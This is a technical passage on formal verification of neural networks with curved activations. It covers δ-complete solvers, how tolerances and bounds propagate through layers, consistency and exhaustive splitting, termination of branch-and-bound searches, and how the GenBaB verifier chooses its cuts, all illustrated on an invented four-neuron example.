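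The tolerance also limits the worst-case complexity. For functions such as addition, multiplication, exp and sine, Gao and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, but only for a uniformly bounded class of formulas, in which all the unknowns lie in one fixed interval and all the functions f_ij come from one fixed finite set. The second restriction is there because evaluating nested functions can take time exponential in the nesting depth. Within such a class, a program can guess a grid point, whose coordinates need only a moderate number of digits, and check it quickly. If the functions include solutions of differential equations, the problem can become PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder.

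### Errors on one side only

When a δ-complete solver answers "unsat", the original formula has no solution, with no tolerance involved. "δ-sat" means only that the weakened formula has a solution. If the formula describes a violation, the solver can therefore raise a false alarm on a safe network, but it can never report that an unsafe network is safe.

This protection depends on how the user frames the question. If the formula asserts something desirable, such as the existence of a setting that keeps a machine stable, then the answer the user hopes for, "δ-sat", is the inexact one, and the setting the solver returns may miss the requirement by up to δ.

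Lowering δ can remove a false alarm. For proving theorems, Gao and colleagues suggest starting with any δ and trying a smaller one whenever the answer is "δ-sat". If the margin m is positive, this reaches a proof as soon as δ drops below m. On a tie, it never terminates.

### When every neuron has its own tolerance

The weakening loosens each equation separately, so its effect depends on how many equations the user writes. To encode a network, the user can substitute each layer into the next and write h as a single function of x, or introduce an unknown for each neuron's output with its own equation, such as n = tanh(z). The two encodings are equivalent without a tolerance, but with one, the second allows every neuron's output to be off by up to δ.

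These errors can grow on their way to the output. Let nₖ be the outputs of layer k, and let Λₖ be the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. If we measure a difference by its largest coordinate, Λₖ is at most the steepest slope of the activation function times the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. The steepest slope is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Let eₖ be the largest error in the outputs of layer k, compared with the true network on the same input. The layer magnifies the error it receives by at most Λₖ, and the tolerance adds up to δ, so

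eₖ ≤ Λₖeₖ₋₁ + δ, with e₀ = 0.

For three layers this gives e₁ ≤ δ, then e₂ ≤ Λ₂δ + δ, then e₃ ≤ Λ₃Λ₂δ + Λ₃δ + δ. For a network with N layers,

e_N ≤ δ · Σₖ (Λₖ₊₁ · Λₖ₊₂ ⋯ Λ_N),

where k runs from 1 to N and the empty product for the last layer is 1. The output error is at most δ times the sum, over all layers, of the product of the Lipschitz constants of the later layers.

An invented three-layer network shows that this bound can be almost exact. Let n₁ = tanh(x), n₂ = tanh(4n₁) and y = 5n₂, with x in [0, 1]. The later layers have Λ₂ = 4 and Λ₃ = 5, so the sum is 20 + 5 + 1 = 26, and with δ = 0.001 the output can be wrong by up to 0.026. The property y > −0.02 holds with a margin of 0.02, since y is never negative on this domain. But at x = 0 the loosened equations allow n₁ = −0.001, n₂ ≈ −0.005 and y ≈ −0.026, which satisfies the violation condition y ≤ −0.02. "δ-sat" is therefore a correct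 answer even though the margin is twenty times δ.

If the formula contains the composed function 5·tanh(4·tanh(x)) instead, the weakened condition is 5·tanh(4·tanh(x)) + 0.02 ≤ 0.001. No x in [0, 1] satisfies it, so the solver must return "unsat". The four-neuron network has the same problem on a smaller scale. Each hidden neuron has an output weight of 1 or −1, so loosening the four neuron equations and the output equation can shift the output by up to 5δ. With δ = 0.01, a solver may return "δ-sat" at m = 0.04.

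The error bound can grow quickly with depth. With ten layers and a Lipschitz constant of 10 for each, the sum 1 + 10 + … + 10⁹ is 1,111,111,111, so guaranteeing an output error below 0.01 would require a δ of about 9 × 10⁻¹². This is a worst case, and errors shrink in flat parts of the tanh curve. If every layer has a constant of ½, the sum stays below 2 at any depth. Giving each pre-activation its own variable and equation can roughly double the error for tanh, and a separate final condition h ≤ 0 adds one more δ.

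An "unsat" answer is exact under either encoding, so the only harm is extra false alarms. The user can check an alarm by running the actual network on the input that the solver returns. If h is well above δ there, that input looked like a violation only because the equations were loosened, but another input could still be a real violation.

The NP-completeness theorem is harder to apply to the composed encoding because every new network is then a new function, and no finite set contains them all. An encoding with one equation per operation avoids this problem, since addition, multiplication and tanh are enough for any depth, and each weight can be an unknown whose interval is a single number. However, this encoding loosens every operation. The robust version of verification that Bournez and colleagues proved NP-complete avoids this trade-off by measuring δ only at the output.

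### Answers of "sat" without a tolerance

A solver can be made to terminate and still report exact violations. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues extended MCSAT, a method that builds up a solution one variable at a time, so that it can return "sat", "unsat" or "δ-sat". It first replaces each exponential or sine in the formula with a new variable, which leaves only polynomials, and solves that simpler problem exactly. It then restores the original functions and computes an interval narrower than δ around the value of each original expression at the solution it found.

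If the interval shows that a condition is false, the procedure adds a constraint that describes the function more accurately near that point and searches again. If the intervals show that every condition it relies on is true, the procedure returns "sat" with a genuine solution. The tolerance applies only when an interval is too wide to decide whether a condition holds. For a composed h at m = −0.1, an interval narrower than 0.01 around h(0) lies entirely below 0, so the violation is certain. At m = 0, the same test is inconclusive at x = 0 unless the interval arithmetic cancels exactly.

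The new unknowns resemble those in the neuron-by-neuron encoding, but errors don't accumulate in the same way, because the procedure puts the functions back and checks the tolerance on the original expression. It also never loosens a purely polynomial condition. Errors can still accumulate if the user writes one equation per neuron in the input, because each equation is then an original condition with its own δ.

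The procedure has a second mode that never returns "δ-sat". It starts with a large δ, halves it after every inconclusive result, keeps the constraints it has learned, and may run forever.

Gallego-Hernández and colleagues compared their tool with dReal, a solver that returns only "unsat" or "δ-sat", on 2,512 formulas with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. With δ = 0.001, their tool returned 101 "sat", 954 "unsat" and 230 "δ-sat", while dReal returned 643 "unsat" and 558 "δ-sat". They proved that 226 of the formulas dReal labelled "δ-sat" have no solution, so at least 40% of those answers were false alarms. Reducing dReal's δ to 10⁻⁹ made little difference. The second mode settled only 17 of the formulas labelled "δ-sat" with the fixed tolerance. The formulas are general arithmetic problems, not neural networks, so these rates may not carry over, but they are a reason not to read "δ-sat" as "probably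 violated".

Other designs also achieve δ-completeness. *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints* (Brauße, Korovin and colleagues, 2021) proves it for a method that approximates curved functions by linear pieces and refines them as the search proceeds. According to Gallego-Hernández and colleagues, however, the tool built on that method doesn't support functions such as exp.

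### Formulas that combine "there is" and "for every"

Finding the minimum of h, rather than its sign, requires the more complicated formula "there is an x such that h(x) ≤ h(y) for every y". *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) gives a δ-complete procedure for such formulas. In the weakened formula, the condition is h(x) ≤ h(y) + δ for every y, so h(x) is within δ of the minimum, which is ε-optimality with ε = δ.

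Kong and colleagues keep a box of candidates for x and look for a counterexample y that rules some of them out. The search for y has its own tolerance, so it may return a y that violates the condition only to within that tolerance. Such a y may rule out nothing, and the procedure could then accept a bad x. To prevent this, they choose 0 < δ′ < η < δ and look for a y that violates the condition by at least η, using a solver with tolerance δ′. Any y they find is a true counterexample, because it violates the condition by at least η − δ′. If they find none, any violation is smaller than η, which is within the permitted δ.

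The paper tests the procedure on standard optimisation problems with δ = 0.0001. On a function with 252,004 local minima, the procedure found the lowest value, −2.2, to five decimals. On EggHolder, its result was 0.0004 above the known minimum, which is more than δ, and the paper does not comment on the difference.

Kong and colleagues also searched for Lyapunov functions, which resemble an energy that is positive away from a system's resting point and falls along every motion. Finding such a function proves that the system settles down. In this search "δ-sat" is the answer the user wants, so the tolerance weakens what the user can conclude from it. For a pendulum, they required one expression to be above 0.5 and another to be below −0.5, with δ = 0.05. A solution of the weakened formula still has the right signs, because 0.45 is positive and −0.45 is negative. For a second system they set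 both thresholds at 0, so the weakened formula allows either expression to have the wrong sign by up to 0.05.

The weakening also shrinks the domain in the pendulum formula. The conditions are meant to hold wherever x₁² + x₂² lies between 0.01 and 1, but after weakening they need to hold only where it lies between 0.06 and 0.95.

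## Bounds that become exact as boxes shrink

Even with a tolerance, a search may never stop, because a valid lower bound can stay far below the true minimum no matter how small the box becomes. Reiner Horst and Hoang Tuy, who wrote a standard textbook on global optimization, call a bounding method consistent if the gap between a box's upper and lower bounds goes to zero along every infinite sequence of nested boxes. If the boxes shrink to a point, L(B) then approaches the value of h at that point.

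Consistency lets the search close boxes on a safe network. Suppose the margin m is positive and a chain of boxes shrinks to the input x*. Consistent bounds approach h(x*), which is at least m, so L(B) becomes positive after finitely many splits and the box closes. With inconsistent bounds, the chain can go on forever even when m is large.

A practitioner can test a bounding method without reading its code:

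1. Pick an input x₀, preferably the one with the lowest value of h found so far.
2. Compute L(B) on boxes around x₀ whose widths halve each time. Reach them by splitting, as the real search would, so that the verifier reuses whatever it normally reuses.
3. Watch the gap h(x₀) − L(B), which should go to zero. If it levels off at 0.3, say, the verifier cannot close the boxes around x₀, even if h is as high as 0.3 there.

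A proof has to cover every point, so passing this test at a few points is only evidence. For most bounding methods, the proof goes through the network one layer at a time.

### Interval arithmetic, layer by layer

Let w be the length of the longest edge of the input box, and let rₖ be the largest interval width that interval arithmetic gives for any output of layer k. At the input, r₀ = w. Let s be the steepest slope of the activation function.

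The pre-activation of a neuron in layer k is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so its interval is at most rₖ₋₁ times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. The activation function can stretch this interval by a factor of at most s. Writing Λₖ for the earlier bound on layer k's Lipschitz constant, s times the largest such sum, gives

rₖ ≤ Λₖrₖ₋₁, and therefore r_N ≤ Λ₁Λ₂⋯Λ_N · w.

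The last layer has no activation function, so s = 1 there. The output interval contains every value that h takes on the box, so its lower end is at most r_N below the true minimum. The product of the Λₖ doesn't depend on the box, so the error goes to zero as w does, which makes interval arithmetic consistent.

The argument uses only the steepness of the activation, so it covers ReLU as well as smooth functions. For activations that both rise and fall, such as GELU and sine, the output interval must include the activation's values at any turning points in the input range. In the running example, Λ₁ = 2 and Λ₂ = 4, so the error is at most 8w, which is much looser than the roughly 1.26w found earlier near x = 0.

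### Lines and convex regions

Tighter methods bound each curved activation with one straight line above it and one below. Where the curve is convex, a tangent lies below it and a chord above; where it is concave, the tangent lies above and the chord below. If the pre-activation range [l, u] includes the point where an S-shaped curve changes from convex to concave, the verifier can use a line that starts at one end of the curve on that range and is tangent to it at another point.

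Each of these lines meets the curve somewhere in [l, u] and is no steeper than s. Between that point and any other point in [l, u], the line and the curve each change by at most s(u − l), so they are never more than 2s(u − l) apart.

The verifier of Shi and colleagues uses linear bound propagation, which starts with the output of h and works back to the input. At each layer it replaces every neuron's output by a line, choosing the lower line if the output's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. The result is a linear function of the input that lies below h on the whole box. Its minimum is easy to find because each input coordinate can be set separately to one end of its interval.

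Consistency follows from adding up the errors that the replacements introduce. At any input in the box, replacing one neuron lowers the value by at most 2s(u − l) times the absolute value of its coefficient. Products of weights and slopes bound the coefficients, whatever the box. As the box shrinks, the widths u − l go to zero by the interval argument, provided that the verifier recomputes the pre-activation ranges for each box with interval arithmetic or something tighter. The total error E therefore goes to zero too. The linear function is within E of h at the input where the linear function is smallest, so L(B) is at most E below the true minimum.

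A convex relaxation treats the pre-activation z and the output n of every neuron as unknowns. It allows any pair (z, n) in a convex region around the curve, such as the region between the two lines, and minimises the network's output over all allowed values. Each n is then within 2s(u − l) of the correct value σ(z). This is like giving every neuron its own tolerance δ, so the same recursion bounds the error in the network's output, with the largest 2s(u − l) in place of δ. The relaxation is consistent because this largest value goes to zero as the boxes shrink.

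If one valid lower bound is consistent, any higher valid bound is too, because it lies between the first bound and the true minimum. A verifier can therefore guarantee consistency by computing the interval bound as well as its main bound and keeping the larger.

### One constant for the whole search

A different approach ignores the layers during the search. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, compute a Lipschitz constant Λ for the entire network before the search begins, using a convex program. Between any two inputs in the domain, h changes by at most Λ times the straight-line distance. No point of a box is further from the centre than half the diameter, the distance between opposite corners, so

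L(B) = h(centre) − (Λ/2) · diam(B)

is a valid lower bound. The upper bound is h(centre), which costs one evaluation of the network.

To prove that their search converges, Entesari and colleagues check two conditions from an earlier branch-and-bound framework. Condition R1 requires the two bounds to be valid on every box. R2 requires that for every ε > 0 there is a diameter below which the bounds of any box differ by at most ε. For their bounds the difference is exactly (Λ/2) · diam(B), so a diameter of 2ε/Λ or less is enough. R2 is slightly stronger than Horst and Tuy's notion of consistency, because the same diameter has to work everywhere in the domain.

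In the running example, Λ = 6 is a valid constant, so an accuracy of 0.01 needs boxes no wider than 0.0033. Proving safety at m = 0.1 only requires an error below 0.1, so every box narrower than 0.033 closes. The guarantee gets weaker as the number of inputs grows. A box with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a small digit image, has a diameter 28 times its edge, so its edges must be 28 times shorter for the same accuracy. Entesari and colleagues aim the method at networks with few inputs.

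The constant Λ stays the same throughout the search without harming consistency, because the bound multiplies it by a diameter that shrinks.

### Staircases for Ising machines

An Ising machine is special-purpose hardware that searches for the lowest-energy setting of many two-valued variables, called spins. To use one for verification, *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces each activation curve with two staircases. It cuts a neuron's pre-activation range into segments of width at most Δ. On each segment, the lower staircase takes the activation's smallest value and the upper one takes its largest. If an activation both rises and falls, the method first writes it as a difference of two increasing functions.

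Spins record which segment a pre-activation falls into. With 32 segments, a binary code reduces the number of spins per neuron from 64 to 10. The solver then minimises over all inputs and segment choices at once, so the method shrinks the steps rather than the boxes.

Li and colleagues prove that the resulting lower and upper bounds on the margin are each within C·Δ of the true value, where the constant C depends on the weights and the slopes of the activations. The proof is another layer-by-layer induction with the same recursion, where each layer adds an error of s·Δ.

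They call the method asymptotically complete because it settles every problem with a nonzero margin once the steps are fine enough. They require Δ < |m|/(2C), although their error bound already gives a verdict for Δ < |m|/C. No single Δ works for all networks, and a problem with zero margin stays undecided at every Δ. In the running example, staircases on the four hidden neurons cause an error of at most 4Δ, so Δ must be below 0.025 to prove safety at m = 0.1. This takes 128 segments for each of the two shorter pre-activation ranges and 256 for each of the longer ones, or 60 spins in total.

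The theorem assumes that the solver finds the true minimum. Li and colleagues acknowledge that practical solvers can fail to find it, and a setting that doesn't attain the minimum may give a value too high to be a lower bound.

Convergence can also fail if the activation function jumps. For example, a neuron might output 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise, and its true pre-activation at some input might be exactly 0. The staircases in earlier layers place the pre-activation in a short interval around 0, so the bounds on the neuron's output are 0 and 1. A smaller Δ shortens the interval, but it still includes the jump, so the bounds stay 1 apart. They remain valid, but they may never decide the property.

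Continuity is enough to avoid this, at least for activations of bounded variation, meaning that their total rise and fall over any finite range is finite. But the error may shrink more slowly than linearly. For the square root of max(z, 0), which is infinitely steep at 0, it shrinks only in proportion to √Δ.

### How a verifier loses consistency

The proofs for lines and convex regions assume that the verifier recomputes each pre-activation range for the current box. Recomputing takes time, so a verifier might instead reuse the ranges from the root box. With interval arithmetic, the bound would then never improve. In the running example, it would stay at −2.757 on every box.

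The damage is harder to notice with convex relaxations. Each of the four neurons contributes a term to g, and each term has a highest convex function that lies below it on the root range. The sum of these four functions has a minimum of −0.819 on [−1, 2], a far better bound than interval arithmetic gives. The table shows the results on boxes centred at x = 0, where g = 0.

| Box width | Interval arithmetic | Convex relaxation, recomputed | Convex relaxation, kept from the root |
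|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.004 | −0.156 | −0.819 |
| 0.5 | −0.540 | −0.040 | −0.819 |
| 0.25 | −0.289 | −0.010 | −0.819 |
| 0.125 | −0.150 | −0.002 | −0.818 |

The recomputed bounds approach 0, but the bound kept from the root approaches −0.809, the value of the four fixed functions at x = 0. At m = 0.1, interval arithmetic closes the box around 0 after six rounds of halving. The search with the fixed relaxation never closes it at any margin up to 0.809.

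Bounds remain consistent if the verifier fixes only the slope of a line at the root and shifts the line up or down to fit each new range. The line still meets the curve somewhere in the range, and its distance from the curve goes to zero with the width. The lower line for the first neuron has a slope of 0.332 at the root, whereas tanh has a slope of 0.420 at the pre-activation 1. On a narrow range of width v around 1, the shifted line is at most about 0.09v below the curve. The bounds converge more slowly than if the verifier also updated the slope, but they lose consistency only if the whole line stays fixed.

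When a verifier splits pre-activation ranges instead of inputs, its bounds can stay loose for another reason. Shi and colleagues update the ranges of the neurons they split, which tightens the lines for those neurons. But the input domain stays the same, so the linear function may reach its minimum at an input that the splits have ruled out. To prevent this, the verifier adds a term for each split, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a loose one.

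Suppose the splits in the running example have narrowed all four pre-activations to tiny ranges just above their values at x = 0.5, where g = 0.403. The lines are then practically tangents, and they add up to

0.403 + 1.253(x − 0.5).

With β = 0 the verifier minimises this over the domain [−1, 2] and gets −1.476, at x = −1. The split also requires x ≥ 0.5, so the verifier may subtract β(x − 0.5), which is never negative on the box. With β = 1 the bound rises to 0.024, and with β = 1.253 it reaches the true value, 0.403. If β stays at 0, splitting the same ranges further doesn't help, because the lines already match the curves.

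### A missing condition in interval constraint propagation

Solvers that answer "unsat" or "δ-sat" also depend on bounds that tighten as boxes shrink. Interval constraint propagation, which Gao and colleagues analysed in 2012, alternates between splitting a box and pruning parts that can't contain a solution. Pruning uses an enclosure ♯f(B), an interval certain to contain every value of f on the box B. For example, take the equation x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. When y is between 2 and 4, the enclosure of x − y² is [−15, −2], which does not contain 0, so the solver can shrink the range of y to [0, 2].

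They require three conditions of a pruning step for the equation f = 0:

- W1: the pruned box lies inside the original box.
- W2: if the pruned box B isn't empty, then ♯f(B) contains 0.
- W3: pruning never removes a point where f = 0.

They prove that, for any δ, some box size makes the procedure δ-complete if and only if pruning meets these conditions. The procedure answers "δ-sat" when it reaches a nonempty box B below that size. They choose the size so that f changes by less than δ between any two points of B. W2 puts 0 in ♯f(B), from which they conclude that |f| is below δ everywhere in B.

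The conclusion would follow if f were 0 somewhere in B, but W2 only guarantees that 0 lies in the enclosure, and the definition of an enclosure sets no limit on its width. Gao and colleagues use f(x) = x² + 1 on [−1, 1] to show why W2 is necessary, and the same function gives a counterexample here. Let the enclosure be [−5, 5] on every box, and let pruning remove nothing. All three conditions hold, yet the search halves the box until it is small enough and then returns "δ-sat", even though f is never below 1. That result is wrong for δ < 1, so the theorem needs another condition.

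The same thing would happen in the running example if the solver kept the pre-activation ranges from the root. At m = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a solver that stops at a fixed box size would report "δ-sat" although h is at least 0.1 everywhere, which is a false alarm outside the permitted tolerance. Its "unsat" answers would remain correct because they rely on W3. The simple search loop would run forever with these bounds.

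Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013), in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, added the missing condition. They require enclosures to be δ-regular, which means that for some constant c the width of ♯f(B) is at most max(δ, c · width(B)). They credit Andreas Eggers and Martin Fränzle with pointing out the technical difficulties that led to this definition. They also changed the stopping rule, so the solver answers "δ-sat" only when the enclosure is narrower than δ. Since 0 and every value of f on B lie in that enclosure, |f| is below δ on the whole box. However, an enclosure whose width stays at exactly δ is δ-regular but never meets the stopping rule. A slightly smaller limit in the definition would fix this.

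In 2018, Kong and colleagues replaced W2 with the requirement that there be a constant c such that, whenever a nonempty pruned box is narrower than ε, every point in it satisfies the constraint weakened by cε. They attribute this definition to the 2012 paper, but it is stronger than the one printed there because it assumes what the earlier proof tried to derive from W2.

Ordinary interval arithmetic on a neural network meets the 2013 requirement, because the layer-by-layer proof gives c = Λ₁Λ₂⋯Λ_N. The 2012 argument can therefore be repaired for a solver that recomputes its intervals on every box.

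## Splitting rules that make the search end

Consistent bounds become accurate only as boxes shrink to a point. Whether the boxes do so depends on the splitting rule, which chooses the edge to cut and where to cut it. If the rule neglects one edge, the search can run forever, even on a network that is safe by a wide margin.

### Exhaustive splitting

A splitting rule is exhaustive if every infinite chain of nested boxes it produces shrinks to a point. The basic rule of Bunel and colleagues, which halves the longest edge, is exhaustive. In a box with n edges, the longest of length W, each cut halves an edge longer than W/2 until none remain. Each such edge needs only one cut, so at most n cuts bring every edge down to W/2 or less. After 10n cuts, the longest edge is at most W/1024.

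Some searches use simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional relatives) instead of boxes. Kearfott (1978), in *A proof of convergence and an error bound*, showed that longest-edge bisection also works for simplices, but with a weaker guarantee. After p cuts of an m-dimensional simplex, the diameter is at most (√3/2)^⌊p/m⌋ times the original, where ⌊p/m⌋ is p/m rounded down. This bound guarantees that a triangle's diameter has halved after ten cuts, while two cuts are always enough to halve a rectangle's longest edge.

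A rule that always cuts the same coordinate is not exhaustive. Suppose a network with two inputs computes h(x, y) = g(x) + g(y) + 0.1, where g is the four-neuron network and both inputs range over [−1, 2]. The margin is 0.1. If the search cuts only x, the boxes get thinner but still span the whole range of y, so interval arithmetic still gives a lower bound of −2.757 on g(y). Since g never exceeds 0.74, the lower bound on h stays below −1.9 on every box, and the search never verifies one.

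Termination also depends on where the rule cuts. On the running example, a rule could cut [−1, 2] at 1.25, then the left part at 0.875, then at 0.6875, and so on, each time removing a slice half as wide as the last. The left part would always contain [−1, 0.5], where the interval bound on g is −1.497, so it would stay open at m = 0.1.

Gao and colleagues rule out ever thinner slices by requiring both parts of a cut interval to keep at least a fixed fraction c of its length, with c between 0 and 1. If the parts don't overlap, neither can be longer than 1 − c times the original. But their definition allows overlap, so two parts that each cover nearly the whole interval would satisfy it even though the search would make almost no progress. The parts must therefore also be required to meet only at the cut.

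With this fixed ratio, a rule is exhaustive if it cuts every edge infinitely often along every endless chain, because each cut multiplies the edge's length by at most 1 − c. Longest-edge cutting does this even when the cuts are off-centre. If the longest edge always stayed above some length w, every cut would shorten an edge longer than w, but each of the n edges can take only finitely many such cuts. The solver that Gao and colleagues describe may cut any edge at least ε long and stops when there are none left, so it cannot keep cutting the same edge forever.

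A search can also converge without an obviously exhaustive rule, but this is harder to prove. ω-subdivision, a rule for simplices, cuts at the point where the relaxation reaches its best value, and that point may lie very close to a face. Kuno writes in *On Convergence of the Simplicial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm* that the rule's convergence was an open problem for years, until Locatelli and Raber proved it in 2000 for the maximisation of convex functions.

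### The termination theorem

Suppose that h is continuous on a closed, bounded box, that the lower bounds are valid and consistent, that the splitting rule is exhaustive, and that the search evaluates h at one point of every box it takes from the list. Then the outcome depends on the margin m:

- If m > 0, the search ends with a proof.
- If m < 0, the search ends with a counterexample, provided that it takes the boxes in a suitable order.
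- If m = 0, the search either happens to test an input where h is exactly 0 or runs forever.

The proof for m > 0 is by contradiction. The boxes form a binary tree, in which each box that the search cuts has two smaller boxes as children. If the search never ended, this tree would be infinite, and by Kőnig's lemma it would contain an infinite chain of nested boxes, none of which closed. Exhaustive splitting makes such a chain shrink to a point. Because the margin is positive, consistent bounds would then close a box in the chain after finitely many cuts, which is a contradiction.

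If m < 0, a box that contains a minimising input can never close, because no valid lower bound there exceeds m. If the search keeps returning to the boxes that contain such an input, it keeps splitting them, and its test points approach the input. Because h is continuous, it eventually falls below 0 at one of these points.

If m = 0, the box around a minimising input can't close either, so the search can end only by testing an input where h is exactly 0. On the running example with the domain [−1, 2], the search never tests such an input, so it doesn't end.

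The running example also shows why the search should test points. Without these tests, the loop could only report that the property holds, and it would run as long on a network with m = −0.1 as on one with m = 0.

### The order of the boxes

The proof for m < 0, unlike the one for m > 0, depends on which open box the search takes next. Depth-first search always takes one of the two newest boxes and goes back to older ones only after closing everything below those two. It needs little memory, because it keeps at most one waiting box for each level of the tree. But it can keep splitting boxes around an exact tie forever while a counterexample lies in a box it hasn't reached.

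Suppose the four-neuron network must satisfy two requirements on [−1, 2]: g(x) > 0, and the output of the first neuron, tanh(x + 1), must stay below 0.95. The property is then

h(x) = min(g(x), 0.95 − tanh(x + 1)).

At x = 2, h is −0.045, so the network is clearly unsafe. A depth-first search that takes left halves first tests the midpoint 0.5, where h = 0.045, and moves on to [−1, 0.5]. On this half the first neuron stays below 0.91, so only g matters, and g has its tie at x = 0. At every depth, one box contains 0 and never closes, so the search keeps splitting there forever and never reaches [0.5, 2], whose midpoint, 1.25, is a counterexample with h = −0.028.

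Best-first search takes the open box with the lowest lower bound. Interval arithmetic gives the left half a bound of −1.497 and the right half −0.856, so the search also starts on the left. It splits that half into boxes with bounds of −0.609 and −0.772. The right half now has the lowest bound, so the search tests x = 1.25 and stops after only three boxes.

This works in general. Suppose that best-first search ran forever with m < 0. It would split an infinite chain of boxes that shrinks to some x*. The search always takes the box with the lowest bound, and the list always contains a box around a minimising input, whose bound is at most m. Every box in the chain therefore had a bound of at most m. These bounds approach h(x*), so h(x*) = m, and the search would have found the violation at a test point near x* and stopped. Breadth-first search, which takes the oldest box, is also safe, because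 it eventually processes every open box.

Both of these orders have to store many open boxes. One compromise, used in *An Interval Partitioning Approach* for constrained optimisation, is to mix depth-first and best-first search. The problem is less serious for a verifier that processes many boxes in parallel on a graphics card, because it handles every open box in each round as long as they all fit in one batch.

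With a tolerance ε, the search ends for every margin, but only if it applies the tolerance in the right place. Bunel and colleagues stop when the lowest bound among all open boxes is within ε of U, the lowest value of h found so far. In a depth-first search, a box that is still waiting can keep that gap above ε forever. In the example, the right half would keep the global lower bound at −0.856 while the search kept splitting boxes around 0. Best-first search avoids this because it always splits the box with the lowest bound.

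Closing any box B as soon as L(B) ≥ U − ε also makes the search end. On an endless chain of boxes that shrinks to x*, the bounds approach h(x*). U is at most the value of h at the latest test point, which also approaches h(x*), so the condition holds after finitely many cuts, in any order and for any m. When no box is left, every closed box has a bound of at least U − ε, so the result is ε-optimal.

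The solver of Gao and colleagues keeps its boxes on a stack, so it searches depth-first. It still terminates because it stops splitting boxes at a minimum size. On the example, it could return "δ-sat" from a tiny box near x = 0. That answer is correct, but a user who runs the network there will see a slightly positive h and may dismiss the answer as a false alarm, even though the network is clearly unsafe at x = 1.25.

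### Cutting pre-activations instead of inputs

The theorem assumes that boxes shrink in input space. Verifiers for large networks instead split pre-activation ranges, and these splits interact in a way that input splits don't.

The four pre-activations of the running example, x + 1, x − 1, 2x + 1 and 2x − 1, all depend on one input, so cutting the first neuron's range [0, 3] at 1.5 is the same as cutting x at 0.5. This should narrow the other three ranges too, but a verifier benefits only if it uses the cut to update them. The table gives the lower bound on g after this one cut, with each neuron's term replaced by the highest convex function below it.

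| What the verifier does with the cut | Half with x ≥ 0.5 | Half with x ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | −0.819 | −0.819 |
| Tightens the first neuron only | −0.320 | −0.537 |
| Also restricts x, through the best multiplier β | −0.290 | −0.537 |
| Also recomputes the other three ranges | 0.164 | −0.297 |
| True minimum | 0.229 | 0 |

Only recomputing all the ranges closes the right half. Passing the constraint to x through a Lagrange multiplier helps much less, because the other three neurons keep their loose functions from the root ranges.

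Cutting the ranges separately also creates boxes that no input can reach. The midpoints of all four ranges correspond to x = 0.5, so if the search cuts each range once at its midpoint, only two of the 16 resulting combinations contain any input other than x = 0.5. In one of the other 14, the first and fourth pre-activations are in their lower halves and the second and third are in their upper halves. Interval arithmetic on that combination gives −2.757, the same bound as at the root. Further cuts always leave a box in this corner with the same bound, so the search would never end, even though no input reaches that box.

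Multipliers solve this problem. Suppose that further cuts require x + 1 ≤ 0.75 and x − 1 ≥ 0.25, which means x ≤ −0.25 and x ≥ 1.25. For a multiplier β ≥ 0, the terms β(x + 0.25) and β(1.25 − x) are at most 0 on any input that meets both conditions, so the verifier may add them to its lower bound. Their sum is 1.5β for every x. With β = 2, the bound on g rises from −2.757 to 0.243, and the verifier can close the empty box.

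A verifier that never detects infeasible combinations stays sound but gets looser bounds. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) temporarily split two or three neurons to bound them jointly. They keep the weakest result over all combinations, so an infeasible one can't make the bound wrong. They also describe a test that detects some infeasible combinations, but leave its use in the main search to future work.

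### How GenBaB picks its cuts

GenBaB, the search that Shi and colleagues built for general curved functions, starts with one round of linear bound propagation and splits only if that fails. For every box, it then has to choose which neuron to split and where.

GenBaB chooses where to cut a neuron's range using a table that it computes once for each network. For each pair of range ends (l, u) on a fine grid, it looks for the point p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on [l, p] and [p, u]. If a neuron feeds several nonlinear functions, as happens in recurrent networks, it adds up their areas. During the search, GenBaB looks up the pair closest to the actual range and cuts at the stored point, or in the middle if the table gives no valid point.

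For a tanh neuron with range [0, 3], such as the first neuron of the running example, the chord below the curve and the tangent above it at the midpoint enclose an area of 1.22. Splitting the range at the midpoint, 1.5, reduces the total area to 0.32. The best split is near 1.13, because the curve bends most in the left part of the range, and it reduces the area to 0.24.

To choose the neuron, GenBaB uses a score called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS). Computing the true bound for every candidate would cost too much, so the score estimates it:

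1. During the initial verification, GenBaB stores two linear functions of the network's input for every neuron that it may cut, one below the neuron's pre-activation and one above it.
2. For each half of a candidate cut, it computes new lines for the functions that the neuron feeds. Using the stored lines for the rest of the network, it obtains a bound of the form h ≥ A·z + c, where z is the neuron's pre-activation.
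3. It replaces z by the stored function of the input and minimises over the input box.

The third step is the shortcut, since it skips all the layers between the neuron and the input. GenBaB then splits the neuron with the most promising estimate. The older score of Bunel and colleagues, designed for ReLU, drops the term A·z instead of following it back to the input.

After a cut, GenBaB updates only that neuron's range and relies on the multiplier to account for the cut in the rest of the network. The third row of the table shows this case for the running example, where the bound on the right half is −0.290 rather than 0.164. This saves a lot of computation in a deep network, because recomputing a neuron's range requires a separate bound propagation that treats the neuron as an output.

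### Adding a guarantee to GenBaB

GenBaB, as Shi and colleagues describe it, doesn't meet the conditions of the termination theorem. Its loop ends only when no boxes remain, which proves the property, or when it times out. The loop doesn't test inputs for counterexamples. In their experiments, a separate attack searches for counterexamples beforehand, so a run would time out if the attack missed a violation.

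The choice of cut points doesn't prevent termination, provided that a stored point counts as valid only if it lies strictly inside the range. Cutting at a stored point makes it an endpoint of the new range, so it can't cut that neuron again further down the chain. Since the table has finitely many entries, all but finitely many cuts on an endless chain fall at the midpoint.

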